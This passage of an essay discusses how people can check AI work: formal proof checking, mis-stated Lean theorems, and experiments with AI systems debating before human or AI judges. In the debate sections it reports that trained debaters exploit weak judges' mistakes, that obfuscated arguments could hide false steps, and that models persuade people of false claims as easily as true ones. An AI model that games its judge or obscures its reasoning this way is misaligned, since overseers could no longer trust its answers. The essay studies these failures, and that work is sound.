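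With a formal proof, Hardwig's chain of trust can end with a fairly small proof-checking program that many people have examined. A mathematician therefore has good reason to believe a theorem even if nobody understands the AI that proved it. A regulator has no comparable reason to trust a trading model.

Some answers are harder to check. Someone who knew that a bank had rigged its CDOs, as in Arora and colleagues' theorem, could prove it by pointing to the group of loans that appeared too often. But an honest bank would have no equally short way to prove that no such group existed.

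### Whether the statement means what people think

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In the theorem, *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers, and *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The example lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any "natural numbers," which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

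This slip would do little damage, because Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, but the theorem would not apply to any number. Similarly, if the Navier–Stokes statement had left out the condition that the outside force must be smooth, the agents could have proved something worthless by applying an infinitely strong force to the fluid.

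Reading a statement can take a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of code to define its terms. The company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. According to the Xena blog, the best evidence that these lines are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the lines carefully.

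OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 showed how easily people can assume that a check covers more than it does. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. But of the 290 theorems with code that Xena considered, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper settles an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, while its code covers only a corollary. Although OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, someone who heard that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

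OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking catches mistakes. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all have lacked it about one time in six.

Checking also takes computing power. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. Xena reports that the checker's own machine ran out of memory, and that he could check the proof only after Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. This is a minor inconvenience for a theorem, but a financial regulator that had to borrow a bank's computers to check the bank's model would depend on the bank it was supervising.

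Engineers already use similar methods to prove that software follows its specification, and governments could do the same. But a proof checker could have confirmed that Robodebt's software did exactly what officials had specified, even though the specification was unlawful.

### Proof indigestion

A proof can be correct, and prove the right statement, without anyone learning much from it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls the result of too many such proofs "proof indigestion." Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

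1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone checks that it is correct.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory that students learn.

AI has made the first stage much faster and is speeding up the second, but the last two depend on people talking, teaching and refereeing. In one test that Tao describes, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable solution to seven of ten new research problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. A website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already had dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check.

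Tao points out that a human proof usually shows where its author struggled, for example in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. A very polished AI proof can make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones, so better writing by AI would help readers less than one might expect. He recommends that mathematicians publish a result only if its authors could give an expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

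*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people can't simply ask for answers and skip the understanding, because without it they often don't know what to ask. Cohn is replying to the objection that a true theorem is useful whether or not anyone can explain it, as aspirin was. An engineer, for example, can rely on a formula without knowing its proof. The title borrows the programming term "technical debt", which means the extra work that taking a shortcut now creates later.

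Cohn's reply seems right about research and less so about everyday use. The engineer needs one formula, and somebody else has already worked out that it was worth finding. If nobody in a field understood its recent results, the field would slowly lose the people who can work out what is worth finding. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster as calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People still play chess for its own sake, and the strongest programs have probably made them better at it. Other fields depend on mathematics, so it matters more if its experts fall behind.

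In finance, too, AI could produce more correct analysis than people can absorb. A bank's AI might write a thousand correct reports a week on the bank's risks, but if board members read only three, the rest would leave them no better informed.

### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

A proof checker can't settle whether a bank is safe or a new drug is worth its price. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate such questions before a human judge who knows less than either. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

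*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In a second arrangement, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser.

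| Share of questions the judge got right | No help | One AI adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the debates gave people most of what they would have learned by reading the stories themselves. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. Persuasive skill seems to help judges find the truth only if somebody equally skilled is arguing the other side.

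The experiment's design favoured debate in two ways. First, the judges were not allowed to read the story, but they would have understood it if they had. Second, genuine quotations were marked, which gave the judges some facts that neither side could fake, much as a proof checker would. Subpostmasters accused on Horizon's evidence did not have this protection.

### Mixed results since then

Debate has done less well in harder conditions. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found later in 2024 that when the debaters had no extra information, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering on their own. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, and debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than a single AI adviser did. It helped people who began with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics.

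Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one, rating the systems on the scale that chess players use. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91 percent, the overseer succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success rates for all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. That is a problem for Brunnermeier's scenario, where the gap between people and AI keeps growing.

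The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 507 people about ten technical subjects that few of them knew, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about their subject. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and, unlike Khan's, had no hidden text to quote from.

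| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

A single AI adviser did not improve people's accuracy. Debate improved it, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, which would be a poor record for a court or a regulator. The results for AI judges depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy could be due to chance, but Gemma's almost certainly was not.

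Adding more AI judges did not solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues had a panel of seven copies of one model discuss the case, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6 percent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they abandoned right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 percent of the time. These results support Brunnermeier's worry about checking an AI with a copy of itself, and suggest that regulators should buy their checking systems from several suppliers.

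Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which training models to debate before a weaker AI judge had this effect, though it also made them better at mathematical reasoning. In other work that year, training with debate reduced such cheating compared with a standard method. Whether debate helps or hurts may depend on how well the judge resists persuasion, which is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer.

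Most people who use AI hear only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge with a single adviser. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure people equally well whether they argued for something true or false. People who confidently held a true belief were harder to argue out of it. But confidence doesn't reliably protect people, because about 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

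### Picking the right answer without understanding it

A debate can lead a judge to the right answer while teaching her very little. Suppose one AI system states the total losses on 1,024 loans and a second disputes the figure. The first must give a subtotal for each half of the loans. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second system points to it. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single loan, which the judge can look up.

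If both systems argue as well as they can, the judge knows which was right about the total. She has read one loan file out of 1,024. But she could not say why the borrowers defaulted or what would happen if house prices fell by 5 percent. By Brunnermeier's definition she does not understand the losses, and if conditions changed she would have to hold another debate.

That may be enough for an auditor, who mainly needs to know whether the accounts are right. It is less useful to a central banker in a crisis, who has to respond to events nobody thought to debate beforehand.

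The method also works best when a question divides into parts. The losses on individual loans can be added up, but whether a new kind of bond could cause a panic depends on how thousands of people would react to one another. A dishonest debater could break an argument about this into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent could not find the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument and have proposed forms of debate that might prevent it, but the support for them is so far mostly theoretical.

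Judges in real debates also rely on cruder signs, such as which side answered the other's questions. Lippmann thought voters should do much the same. Lupia's example of the drivers shows that simple signs can work, but a debater who knows which signs a judge relies on can learn to produce them.

### When the dispute is about aims

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with a right answer that they already know. Many political disputes have no such answer. With inflation at 6 percent, two AI systems might agree that returning to 2 percent within one year instead of three would eliminate 200,000 more jobs. They could still argue about whether lowering inflation faster was worth the lost jobs, and no experiment could show that the judge had chosen correctly.

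Debate would lose its main advantage in disputes over aims. It is supposed to work because false claims are easier to attack than true ones, but there is no reason to think that a fairer aim is easier to defend than a less fair one. The more persuasive system might win, and people might end up wanting what it had argued for.

AI systems could still help by working out what each option would do and who would pay for it, which would fit Harari's division of labour between experts and voters. But facts and aims are often mixed together, and people may not notice that they have a choice. In the Albanian example, the weight given to price decided which company won the school contract. Parents could easily have an opinion about how much quality should matter in a school, but somebody would first have to tell them that the weight was a choice.
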